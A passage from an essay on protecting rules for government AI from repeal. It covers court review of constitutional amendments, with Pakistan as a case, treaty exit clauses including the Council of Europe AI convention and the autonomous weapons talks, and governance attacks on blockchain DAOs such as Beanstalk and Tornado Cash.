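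The amendment created a Federal Constitutional Court and gave it the Supreme Court's power over constitutional questions and any pending constitutional cases. The International Commission of Jurists' *Pakistan* (2025) notes that the president appointed the first chief justice on the prime minister's advice, then appointed the first group of judges in the same way after consulting the new chief justice. The amendment also gave lifelong immunity from prosecution to the president and to the field marshal who commands the armed forces.

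The government argued that the Supreme Court had a backlog of more than 56,000 cases and needed to shed some work. That is a real problem, and many democracies have separate constitutional courts. But according to Malik, critics replied that about 2.3 million cases were waiting in the lower courts, where the amendment did little to help. The backlog also doesn't explain why the prime minister had to choose the first judges.

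Opponents then struggled to find a court that would hear them. Supreme Court officials refused to accept a petition from four Islamabad judges because it now belonged in the new court. A lawyer asked the new court to strike down the amendment that had created it, according to Dawn's *Federal Constitutional Court moved against law that created it*. In August 2026 the Supreme Court's registrar turned away another challenge and again pointed to the new court, as APP's *SC Registrar’s Office returns petition challenging 27th Constitutional Amendment* reports. The new court's judges have an obvious reason to uphold the amendment, because their jobs depend on it.

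Earlier rulings may not help the challengers either. In 2015 most of the Supreme Court's judges accepted that amendments had some limits, despite two clauses, dating from military rule in 1985, that closely resemble those India's court struck down in *Minerva Mills*. But Geo News' *27th Constitutional Amendment poses 'serious threat' to judicial independence*, summarising a statement by Amnesty International, notes that the Supreme Court's past judgments do not bind the new court.

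The two courts now disagree about their relative authority. The Supreme Court has accepted much of its loss of jurisdiction. In July 2026 it ruled that it could no longer hear appeals, or even grant bail, in cases brought under the main anti-corruption law, according to Ijaz (2026), in *Supreme Court rules it no longer has jurisdiction to hear NAB appeals*. But it has insisted that the two are "coordinate courts" and neither is subordinate, as Geo News reports in *SC, FCC have distinct jurisdictions, neither is subordinate, rules Supreme Court*. The new court, however, now considers even its passing remarks on points of law binding on every other court, Hasnaat Malik (2026) writes in *FCC says its legal observations binding on Supreme Court*. Both courts had taken up a case about moving the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan to a hospital, and by early November neither had resumed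 hearing it.

Hungary's government enlarged its court, while Pakistan's government left the old judges in place and moved their cases elsewhere. Rules on who appoints judges and how long they serve would not have prevented the change in Pakistan, so a constitution would also have to protect the reviewing court's jurisdiction.

### The democratic objection

Critics object that a few judges can overrule a very large majority, which then has no higher vote to appeal to. If a court misreads an ordinary statute, the legislature can pass a clearer one, and if it misreads the constitution, the country can amend it. But if it rules an amendment unconstitutional, people can only adopt a new constitution, change the judges or defy the ruling. Unamendable clauses can therefore make a revolution more likely, as Roznai acknowledges.

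Roznai replies that the people can still change anything, so long as they act themselves and not through officials. This works less well in practice, because someone has to organise a constituent assembly, and that is normally the government the doctrine was meant to restrain. Colombia's court also blocked a referendum on a third presidential term. A defender of that ruling could argue that a referendum run by a popular president is not a free act of the whole people, but the same could be said of many votes that founded constitutions.

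Landau and Dixon have made a more modest case for the doctrine. They argue that courts should use it mainly against changes that threaten democracy itself, and should treat it as a speed bump. A ruling forces a leader to start again with a different method, which takes time and attracts attention, and an election may come before the leader succeeds. In India, Parliament needed four years and a new election to reverse *Golaknath*. If the public still wants the change after such a delay, the court will usually give way or new judges will join it.

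This seems the better defence, and it also suggests when courts should hold back. Judges have good reason to step in when an amendment protects the people who passed it from losing power, as the 39th Amendment protected Indira Gandhi. They have much less reason when it mainly affects their own powers, or when it passed with the opposition's support. The record is too small and varied to show whether the doctrine does more good than harm. It seems to work best in the countries that need it least, where the court is already independent and the leader is willing to obey it.

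### Which AI rules a court could protect

Hardly any rules on government AI are in constitutions, so a doctrine about constitutional amendments would rarely apply to them directly. If a legislature repeals a statute that bans armed drones at demonstrations, a court can restore the ban only if it finds that a higher law forbids what the repeal allows. In the earlier hypothetical, in which a parliament widened the definition of "domestic emergency", the judges could have tested the new definition only against general rights such as the right to life.

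The prospects for a challenge depend on what kind of rule the government has changed.

| Change | What a court could ask | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An amendment removes a constitutional right against surveillance | Whether it destroys an essential feature, in countries that accept the doctrine | American courts would almost certainly refuse |
| A new statute lets AI search private messages | Whether the searches violate a constitutional right | People cannot show that the government searched their messages |
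| A department loosens its own directive on weapons | Whether the new text conflicts with a statute | Few people can sue, and courts defer to the military |
| An official waives a ban for one system | Whether the waiver goes beyond the official's powers | Nobody outside may know about the waiver |
| An operator changes a system prompt | Whether a particular decision by the system was lawful | The person affected sees only the decision |

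Courts can still derive fairly detailed limits on government AI from a general right, as Germany's Constitutional Court did in February 2023, even though no clause in the German constitution mentions AI. The court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police use software to search large amounts of data for links between people. Hesse's police were using a system built by the American company Palantir. The court held that both laws allowed such analysis in too many situations, given how deeply it intrudes on people's control over their own data. It struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own.

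The delegation argument also works better for lower rules than for constitutions. When a statute lets a minister update a list of approved AI uses, it states the terms of the delegation, so a court doesn't have to guess what the people intended. The principle from *Minerva Mills* carries over easily, since a minister who can update the list can't use that power to abolish the conditions for being on it. A legislature that wants judges to enforce this should put the conditions in the statute and leave the details to the minister. This wouldn't stop a legislature from repealing the statute.

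### Standing, secrecy and speed

Before a court can consider any of this, somebody must have standing, the right to bring the case. Germany lets people directly challenge a statute that authorises secret surveillance, because they could never prove that the police had used it on them. In *Minerva Mills*, the judges similarly reviewed the 42nd Amendment without waiting for a later law to harm the company, because the amendment itself already permitted such laws.

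The US Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, the foreign surveillance law, because they regularly spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to monitor. The court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the challengers could not show that interception of their own communications was "certainly impending". People targeted by an AI system that secretly searched messages would probably face the same problem.

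Challenging the use of weapons in court is harder still. In 2010 Anwar al-Awlaki's father asked a federal court to stop the government from killing his son, an American citizen in Yemen. The judge ruled that the father lacked standing and that the targeting decision was a political question for the other branches. A drone strike killed al-Awlaki the following year. If American courts won't review a decision to kill a named citizen, they are unlikely to review a change in how much human judgment a weapon requires.

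A country can solve part of the standing problem by letting legislators sue. In France, 60 members of either house can send a new law to the Constitutional Council before it takes effect. The council has a month to rule, or eight days if the government declares the matter urgent. The opposition nearly always has 60 members, and they don't have to prove that the law has harmed them. A similar procedure could cover regulations and directives that loosen limits on government AI, with cleared judges and legislators reading any secret parts. The US could not easily copy this procedure, because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that six members of Congress could not challenge a statute merely because it reduced their power as legislators. The Court has since limited Congress's power to let people sue when they have suffered no concrete harm.

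Court review of an amendment after it passes is usually slow. India's Parliament passed the 42nd Amendment in 1976, and the Supreme Court struck down its main clauses in 1980. Israel's court took about five months to rule on the reasonableness amendment, which is quick for a constitutional case, but a government can deploy a new AI system in much less time. A court can suspend a change while it considers the case, which matters more for AI than for most subjects because the harm may be irreversible. But the court must first learn of the change, so a waiting period that starts with publication would make review much more effective.

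Even after a prompt ruling, the officials who run an AI system can ignore the judgment or follow it slowly, as they can with any other order. If the system itself is designed to follow the law, its developers must decide which court's rulings it should treat as binding. In Pakistan, two senior courts disagree about whether one binds the other. In Honduras in 2015, the proper court issued a valid judgment allowing the president to stand again, so such a system would have treated the president as eligible.

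## Treaties as an outside limit on changing domestic rules

A leader who takes over a country's courts still can't choose the judges of an international court or the governments of other countries. A government can therefore help protect a rule by promising other states in a treaty to keep it. A later government that dropped the rule would break the treaty unless it left first.

### Why a government would bind its successors

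In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik explained why governments make such promises. He studied the 1949–50 negotiations that produced the European Convention on Human Rights, in which the main dispute was whether members had to accept outside review of how they treated their own citizens. Britain, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries were secure democracies with the least to fear from review, yet they opposed making it compulsory. France, Italy and Ireland, where democracy was young or had recently collapsed, supported compulsory review.

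Moravcsik argues that outside review limits every government's freedom but mainly benefits a government that fears its successors. Italian ministers could imagine communists or fascists taking power, and an international court might slow them down or alert other countries. British ministers saw little danger of that, so they would have given up freedom for almost no benefit. By the same reasoning, a government that distrusts its possible successors should want to promise other states that it will not use AI to spy on the opposition.

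A treaty promise makes a reversal harder but doesn't prevent it. After army officers seized power in Greece in 1967, four other governments brought a case against them under the European convention. In December 1969 the officers announced that Greece was leaving, and they ruled until 1974. The European Court of Human Rights awarded Hungary's dismissed chief justice, András Baka, €70,000 but could not give him his job back. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that unlimited presidential re-election conflicts with the American Convention on Human Rights. El Salvador, a party to that convention, abolished its term limits four years later.

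Broader studies disagree about whether human rights treaties improve how countries behave. Oona Hathaway (2002) found that countries that joined often behaved no better afterwards, and sometimes worse. Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), found improvements mostly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where people had both a reason to invoke a treaty and some chance of being heard. Abusive amendments seem most likely in those same countries, so her finding is encouraging if it holds for treaties on AI.

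A treaty may also have no effect in a country's own courts. In the US, a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, and courts won't enforce many treaties until Congress writes them into law. A law-following AI agent would presumably obey the statute rather than the treaty.

### Exit clauses

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the international law specialist Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral agreements since 1945. He argued that easy exit encourages governments to join treaties and accept stricter duties, because they can leave if a treaty works out badly. But it also makes their promises less reliable, since a government can withdraw when a duty becomes inconvenient.

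Exit terms vary a great deal.

| Treaty | Notice required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol abolishing the death penalty (1989) | No withdrawal clause | None |
| European Convention on Human Rights (1950) | Six months | Only after five years as a member |
| Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998) | One year | Duties from the period of membership continue |
| Landmine convention (1997) | Six months | No exit during an armed conflict the country is fighting in |
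| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1980), which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers | One year | No exit during an armed conflict or occupation |
| Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) | Three to four months | None |

The Philippines abolished the death penalty in 2006 and joined the international protocol against it the next year. The protocol has no withdrawal clause, and under general treaty law a country can't leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. President Rodrigo Duterte wanted to restore the death penalty, and in March 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to do so by 217 to 54. But the Senate's justice committee had suspended its hearings in February to ask whether the protocol allowed this, and the bill never passed the Senate. The treaty gave opponents a good argument,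 although the Catholic Church also campaigned against the bill and some senators would have opposed it anyway.

President Rodrigo Duterte gave notice in March 2018 that the Philippines would leave the International Criminal Court, a month after its prosecutor began looking into killings in his war on drugs. The withdrawal took effect a year later, but the court kept its authority over crimes committed while the country was a member, and Philippine police arrested Duterte on its warrant in March 2025. By then he had left office and fallen out with his successor, so the arrest depended on a change of government. Still, leaders have less reason to leave a treaty if leaving doesn't free them from responsibility for past acts. An AI treaty that still held leaders responsible for past violations after their countries left might deter abuse better than one that only required longer notice.

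### Five countries leave the landmine convention

Members of the landmine convention may not use, make or stockpile anti-personnel mines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Finland announced in April that it also planned to leave. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities, including 81 to 1 in Estonia and 413 to 15 in Poland. The Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later.

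The notice period kept the ban in force for those months and gave neighbouring countries and mine-clearance charities time to object, but no government reversed its decision. The period began only after each parliament had voted, and no other member could refuse or postpone a withdrawal. Poland used the time to prepare, and in December 2025, two months before its exit took effect, a deputy defence minister told Reuters that the country would start producing mines.

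The rule against leaving during a war is meant to hold countries to the ban when they are most tempted to break it. It may also have led the five countries to leave sooner, since a country that expects an invasion has to leave beforehand or remain bound until the war ends. Ukraine was already at war when it decided to leave, so in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending its obligations instead. The convention doesn't provide for suspension, and several members objected.

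These withdrawals were not abusive, because mines on a border don't help a government stay in power. Supporters would say they corrected a rule that had become mistaken, and critics would answer that mines keep killing civilians for decades after a war. The six-month wait was short enough for governments that wanted to prepare for an invasion, but it would also let a leader get out of a treaty on AI surveillance before the next election.

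### Who may withdraw at home

A treaty specifies how a country leaves, but the country's own law determines who may give notice of withdrawal. In the US, presidents need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, but they have usually left treaties without seeking anyone's approval.

The Supreme Court left this unsettled in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress had sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should stay out of. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed, but thought the case had come too early because Congress as a whole had not yet confronted the president.

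Congress later tried to slow withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members make unarmed observation flights over each other's territory. A 2019 statute required the administration to tell Congress at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting. In September the Justice Department concluded that the requirement unconstitutionally interfered with the president's powers, and in November the US left. The Biden administration decided not to rejoin, and Russia left in December 2021. A later president can easily reissue a domestic directive, but may find that other countries have left a treaty in the meantime.

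The statute on leaving NATO is much stricter. Since December 2023 it has forbidden a president to withdraw without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It also bars spending money on an unauthorised withdrawal and lets Congress's lawyers challenge one in court. This should answer Powell's objection, because Congress has now taken a position. But no court has tested the statute, and the Justice Department's argument about Open Skies would apply to it too. A similar statute could protect an AI treaty if the US joined one.

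British and South African judges have been more willing to intervene. In *Miller* (2017) the UK Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to three that ministers could not begin leaving the European Union without an act of Parliament, because leaving would remove rights that Parliament had put into domestic law. A month later the High Court in Pretoria ruled that South Africa's government had acted unconstitutionally by giving notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court without first asking parliament, and the government revoked the notice.

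The reasoning in *Miller* depends on the link between the treaty and domestic law, so a British government could probably withdraw from an AI treaty without parliament's consent if no statute had put the treaty's rights into effect. Requiring that consent also restrains only a leader who lacks a majority in parliament. Parliament authorised Brexit within two months of the ruling, and all five parliaments that voted on leaving the landmine convention agreed to leave.

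### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries. Countries that join the treaty must regulate AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them (Council of Europe, 2024). They must take measures to stop AI from undermining democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. They must also give people enough information to contest decisions that rely heavily on AI.

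These duties cover many of the abuses a leader might want to make legal, but the exclusions are wide. The convention does not cover national defence, an exclusion the European Commission (2025) traces to the Council of Europe's founding statute. Members also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities will respect international law and democratic institutions. But a government that wanted to search its opponents' messages could call the search counter-intelligence, and somebody would then have to show that the label was false.

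No court enforces the convention. Members must report within two years of joining on what they have done, set up independent oversight bodies at home, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A conference of the members can recommend how to interpret the text. The domestic oversight bodies may be more useful than the conference because they could investigate particular systems, but a leader could appoint the people who sit on them.

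A government can leave the treaty at any time without giving reasons or getting anyone else's consent. Its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, which is sooner than under the landmine convention.

The convention isn't in force yet, so there is nothing to leave. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May. At least four more signatories have to ratify, and at least three of those must be member states, because the EU isn't one. The signatories include the US, the UK, Canada and Japan, but not China or Russia.

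Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but has mostly served as a signal. Signing improves a government's reputation without the parliamentary vote and new domestic rules that ratifying may require. Before ratifying, signatories have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but a government can end this duty by announcing that it won't ratify.

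Moldova, Armenia, Ukraine and several Balkan countries have signed the treaty, roughly the insecure democracies one would expect from Moravcsik's account, but none had ratified it by late October. Signing alone is weak evidence of commitment. Georgia, for example, signed on the first day, a few months after its parliament passed a law against "foreign influence" that critics saw as an attack on independent groups.

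Negotiators accepted a weaker text to attract more countries. Hoxtell (2025) reports in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the European Commission and many EU members put broad participation ahead of ambition, partly because the EU's own AI Act would bind them anyway. The US, the UK, Canada and Japan pressed for flexibility. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for national security and much of the private sector to limit the convention's effect, but thinks general principles will adapt better to new technology. Helfer's reasoning implies that mild duties and an easy exit should make joining attractive. The convention has both, but after two years it has many signatures and hardly any ratifications.

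If the convention enters into force, it may bind EU countries more firmly than others. The EU joined for the whole bloc, and the treaties it joins bind its member states. A member government could therefore withdraw from the convention only by leaving the EU or persuading the EU to withdraw. It could still rely on the convention's exclusions for defence and national security.

### The autonomous weapons talks

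Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. Before their review conference in November 2026, an expert group had settled on elements of a possible agreement but had not decided whether it would be binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). By then, American and Russian diplomats had already gotten several safeguards removed from the draft.

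Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that the conference open formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Several formal meetings were cancelled earlier in the week because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

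The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so members agreed to "develop" an agreement over the next two years, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also recommend whether the agreement should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the compromise a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, since 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee a month earlier.

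Her optimism has some basis, since members had previously agreed only to talk. But the same countries can block a binding text in 2028. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to start again outside the consensus rule. Canada did this with landmines in 1996, after talks under the same convention had produced only partial limits. More than 120 countries signed a complete ban the following year, but the US, Russia and China did not join.

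Even a strong weapons treaty might not stop a government from using armed drones against its own citizens. Since a 2001 amendment, the conventional weapons convention has covered civil wars for the members that accepted it, but not riots and other internal disturbances. The AI convention doesn't cover national defence, so a president who used the army's autonomous drones against a crowd of strikers might violate neither treaty. General human rights treaties protect the right to life in both civil wars and internal disturbances, but they don't require a human to approve each target.

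### Checking, absent rivals and correcting mistakes

Other governments can punish a breach only if they find out about it. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update could remove a drone's need for an operator's approval without changing how the drone looks. Few armies would let foreigners read their targeting software. Logs of each decision might help, though the army that keeps the logs could alter them.

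A promise about a country's written rules is easier to check. Governments could agree, for example, to publish any change that loosens their limits on AI and to wait six months before applying it. Foreign diplomats and journalists could read the official gazette, and a leader who shortened the wait by domestic vote would breach the treaty. The delay would therefore still be useful even where one party controls parliament. The agreement would not reveal secret waivers or classified directives.

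Rivals who refuse to join are a serious problem for rules on fighting. Russia's absence from the landmine convention was a major reason its neighbours left, and an army that faces unrestricted autonomous weapons would come under the same pressure. Ukraine provides some evidence to the contrary. It uses drones more than almost any other country and faces Russia directly, yet the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua lists it among the states that supported or were open to a protocol on autonomous weapons. That may be weak evidence of what Ukraine would accept in a final text.

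Rivals staying out of a treaty matters much less when the treaty limits how a government treats its own people, because such limits put a country at little disadvantage in a war. Treaties therefore seem better suited to protecting domestic limits than limits on battlefield use, although governments have spent much more effort negotiating about weapons.

Treaties can also make mistakes hard to correct. An amendment to the AI convention needs approval from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and then acceptance by every member. With 40 members, one reluctant parliament could hold up a correction that the other 39 wanted. The short notice period for withdrawal makes this less dangerous, because a country stuck with a harmful rule can leave within months. A treaty should not combine unanimous amendment with no right to withdraw, unless it contains a prohibition that is very unlikely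 to become mistaken. The ban on executions is a reasonable candidate because new technology will hardly affect the arguments for it. But a treaty that defined "autonomous weapon" under the same restrictions on amendment and withdrawal could be out of date before it entered into force.

Some treaties let their members update details without unanimity. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, members can adjust the schedules for phasing out listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that also needs majorities among both developed and developing countries. The adjustment binds all members, including those that voted against it. An AI treaty could use a similar vote to add new kinds of software to its definitions, but require every member's consent to remove any.

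## Delays and takeovers in blockchain governance

Governments have entrenched very few AI rules, so there is almost no record of people trying to get around one. Organisations that run on blockchains have a longer record. A blockchain is a database that many independent computers keep in agreement, and a smart contract is a program stored on it that runs as written. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) uses smart contracts to let members vote on changing its software and spending its money. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, cites an estimate that these organisations controlled more than $30 billion.

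Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) are useful evidence because software carries out a passed amendment automatically, so officials don't have to cooperate and usually can't delay it. A government staffed mostly by obedient AI would share some of this weakness. If a DAO's amendment rule has a flaw, members tend to find out within days, when money disappears, and anyone can look up the votes and payments afterwards.

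### How a change passes at Compound

Compound is a program for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency. Each of its COMP tokens carries one vote, which the holder can cast or delegate. The periods below come from Compound's documentation and from a proposal on the voting website Tally (2021) to lengthen the review so that members could check new code and move their votes in time.

| Earliest day | What happens |
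|---|---|
| 0 | Someone with more than 25,000 votes submits a proposal, including the code that will run if it passes |
| 2 | The review ends, the software records how many votes everyone has, and voting opens |
| 5 | Voting closes. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and it has at least 400,000 votes in favour, the quorum |
| 7 | The timelock ends, and anyone can trigger the code |

A timelock is software that enforces a fixed delay between when a change is approved and when it takes effect. The legislative delays described earlier depend on officials respecting them, but the program that holds Compound's funds does not release the money early, regardless of who requests it.

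### How long a delay has to be

A delay is useful only if people can do something before it ends:

**Delay > time to notice the bad change + time to organise + time to cancel it or leave**

Suppose a programmer spots a trap in a Compound proposal one day after it passes and needs half a day to convince others. That leaves half a day of the two-day timelock, which is enough if a committee can cancel the proposal in an hour, but not if cancelling takes another seven-day vote. In that case, members have half a day to withdraw their money.

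Opponents have the whole seven days to respond if a proposal's danger is obvious from its text, but only two days if they don't learn until the end of the vote that the proposal will pass.

The time needed to cancel a decision depends on who can cancel it. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) covers 52 emergency interventions on blockchains. Small groups of key holders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes and councils in 60 to 90 minutes, while decisions by vote took days or weeks. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) covers 48 large DAOs. Among those that vote on the blockchain itself, nine had no delay before execution and the others waited one to three days. A delay of one to three days gives a council enough time to cancel a decision but is usually too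 short for a second vote.

Long delays also hold up repairs. Boardroom describes how this became a problem for Compound after a faulty update to the software that supplies it with prices. The members knew what was wrong, but Compound's amendment rule required them to wait at least seven days to fix it.

### Beanstalk: votes that existed for seconds

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to stay worth a dollar. Its emergency procedure allowed a two-thirds vote to pass a change 24 hours after it was proposed. In April 2022 an attacker submitted proposals that would empty the treasury, one of them presented as a donation to Ukraine, and waited the required 24 hours.

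On 17 April the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A program pays out and collects a flash loan within a single transaction, so the borrower needs no collateral. The attacker used the money to buy nearly 80% of the votes, passed the change, took the funds and repaid the loan, all in that same transaction. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million.

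Beanstalk's 24-hour delay worked as designed, but it applied to the proposal and not to the votes. Members could have read the code during that day, but they had no sign that the proposal might pass. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) says the missing safeguard was a holding period for newly acquired votes. Beanstalk's emergency route skipped most of the usual wait without adding any check on who was voting.

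### Tornado Cash: code that changed after the vote

Tornado Cash mixes users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In May 2023 its members approved an attacker's proposal that closely resembled one they had already accepted. The attacker had included a function that let the approved program destroy itself, and on 20 May used that function to replace the program with different code.

The new code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones, according to The Defiant's *Hackers Steal $1M From Tornado Cash, Then Propose to Fix Governance Takeover*. The attacker took 483,000 of the organisation's tokens and sold most of them for about $890,000. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that the attacker's proposal to return control passed on 26 May by 517,000 votes to none. The other members could not have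 outvoted the attacker.

Review failed as a safeguard here because nothing guaranteed that the code the members approved was the code that would run. A longer delay would not have helped, because the members were inspecting the wrong program.

Most voters never read the code. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, built a tool that simulates a proposal and uses a language model to look for a passage in its description that justifies each action. They applied it to more than 10,000 executed proposals and identified 69 as malicious, nine of which the affected projects have so far confirmed. Another 475 had descriptions careless enough to mislead voters. Under 1% of the proposals were flagged as malicious, but a single malicious proposal can empty a treasury. Legislators who vote on a summary of a technical change to government AI would rely on that summary in the same way.

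### Steem: votes cast by custodians

Steem is a social network on a blockchain. Its token holders elect 20 "witnesses", who run the main computers and decide which software updates to adopt. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron, bought the company behind Steem, along with a large stock of tokens that the company had promised not to use for voting. The witnesses feared he would break the promise, so they adopted an update that froze those tokens.

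On 2 March the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex committed more than 42 million tokens, mostly their customers', to voting (DSHR's Blog, 2020). They and Sun's side voted out all 20 leading witnesses and reversed the freeze on Sun's tokens. Binance's chief executive said he had mistaken the move for a routine upgrade. Binance and Huobi soon withdrew their votes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020), but by then Sun could vote with his tokens again.

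Steem's voting rule treated whoever held a token as its owner and let holders vote with newly committed tokens at once. Many users left within weeks for Hive, a copy of the network without Sun's stock of tokens. Hive later added a 30-day delay before newly committed tokens count in elections for witnesses. In May 2020, an update to Steem seized tokens worth roughly $5 million from accounts linked to Sun's opponents.

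Sun's complaint was reasonable, because the witnesses had frozen property he had just bought. Each side used its temporary control of the amendment process to disable the other, and neither had to wait before changing the rules.

### Compound: a majority hidden until the last half-hour

In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound to move 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group had designed. Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) shows that an attempt from 15 July failed, with 118,530 votes in favour and about 578,660 against. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* reports that the group tried again with Proposal 289, which passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

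Pahari and colleagues found that 82% of the yes votes on Proposal 289 arrived in the last 34 minutes. Before that, the proposal had roughly 118,600 votes, almost exactly as many as the failed attempt had received, so opponents had good reason to think they were winning. The attackers had spent four months buying tokens through 29 accounts and had borrowed more. Members suspected them of holding about 325,000 tokens, less than half the true number.

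Low turnout made this possible. Only 57 accounts voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. Pahari and colleagues also suggest that opponents grew complacent after the earlier attempts. That explanation is doubtful, because Proposal 289 drew more votes against it than its predecessor did. The fixed closing time seems a more important failure. The quorum didn't help, because the attackers could meet it alone.

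The timelock then helped by giving Compound two days to negotiate before the money could move. In that time, the group agreed to drop the $24 million transfer in return for work on a new product that would pay COMP holders, as described in The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote*.

### Newer attacks on neglected organisations

Recent attackers have looked for organisations whose members have stopped paying attention. In March 2026 someone spent about $1,800 on tokens in Moonwell, a lending program, and proposed taking control of contracts that held $1.08 million. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* reports that buying the tokens, making the proposal and reaching the quorum took 11 minutes. Voting stayed open for several days, and at one point 68% of the votes were against the proposal, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's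 *Moonwell faces $1 million governance attack*.

Bonk DAO was less lucky. Hypernative (2026), a security company that sells protection against such attacks, reports that an attacker bought just over 1% of the token supply that July for about $4.1 million, enough to meet the approval threshold. Members had five days to vote against the attacker's proposal, but hardly any did. There was no timelock, so the attacker could carry out the proposal as soon as voting closed. The treasury lost tokens worth about $20 million at the price the attacker had paid, and the attacker also got back the tokens used to vote.

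### Fixing votes before the proposal

Measuring everyone's voting power at a time before the proposal appears stops anyone from winning with a majority borrowed for a few seconds. A stricter version counts how long a member has held each token. Both rules would have defeated the flash loan at Beanstalk. A 30-day holding rule would also have stopped the 11-minute purchase at Moonwell, but neither approach would have stopped the Golden Boys, who bought over four months.

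In most of the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, a token has no vote until its holder registers it or assigns it to a delegate. On average, only 5% of all tokens took part in recent votes. If the software fixes the list of eligible tokens before anyone has seen the proposal, holders who register or delegate the other tokens only after seeing it can't help to defeat it.

A government could similarly limit votes on a change to an AI rule to officials who were in office when the change was proposed. This would stop a leader from adding four judges to a court to win a pending case. But a patient leader would appoint the judges first and propose the change later.

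### Security councils

Many DAOs give a small group the power to cancel proposals or pause the software. This group, usually called a security council or guardian, acts when a set number of its members sign with their cryptographic keys. Pahari and colleagues examined ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to force a proposal through. Five failed, and in each a trusted body could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. In one of the successful attacks, such a body existed but did nothing. Ten cases are few, and organisations with a council may be more careful in other ways, but the pattern suggests that these bodies help prevent takeovers.

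A council can stop a proposal only if there is a delay before it takes effect. At Beanstalk, the vote and the theft happened in one transaction, so even a council that responded within a minute would have been too late without a timelock to delay the proposal.

Elem and Talmon set out what a DAO gains and loses from emergency powers:

**Expected cost = standing cost + Σ chance of incident × (time to contain it × damage per hour + disruption caused by the intervention)**

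The standing cost is what members lose because somebody holds the power, even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an incident has a 2% chance of happening in a year and does $1 million of damage an hour. A vote that takes 168 hours to stop it adds $3.36 million to the expected annual cost, while a council that takes 90 minutes adds $30,000. If both cause the same disruption, the council is worth having as long as its standing cost is less than about $3.3 million a year. The standing cost is the hardest part to measure. Elem and Talmon estimate it partly by using software to judge the mood of forum posts, which is a crude method.

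A council can also misuse its veto. At Venus, another lending program, the guardian cancelled a proposal that most of the votes supported. This probably prevented a theft, but the guardian could just as easily have blocked a correction with majority support.

Putting an expiry date on emergency powers reduces the ongoing risk of having them, but they may expire before they are needed. Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, let its team pause each trading pool only for a fixed period after launch. When an attacker struck in November 2025, the team could pause the newer pools, but its power to pause some older ones had expired, and the attacker drained them.

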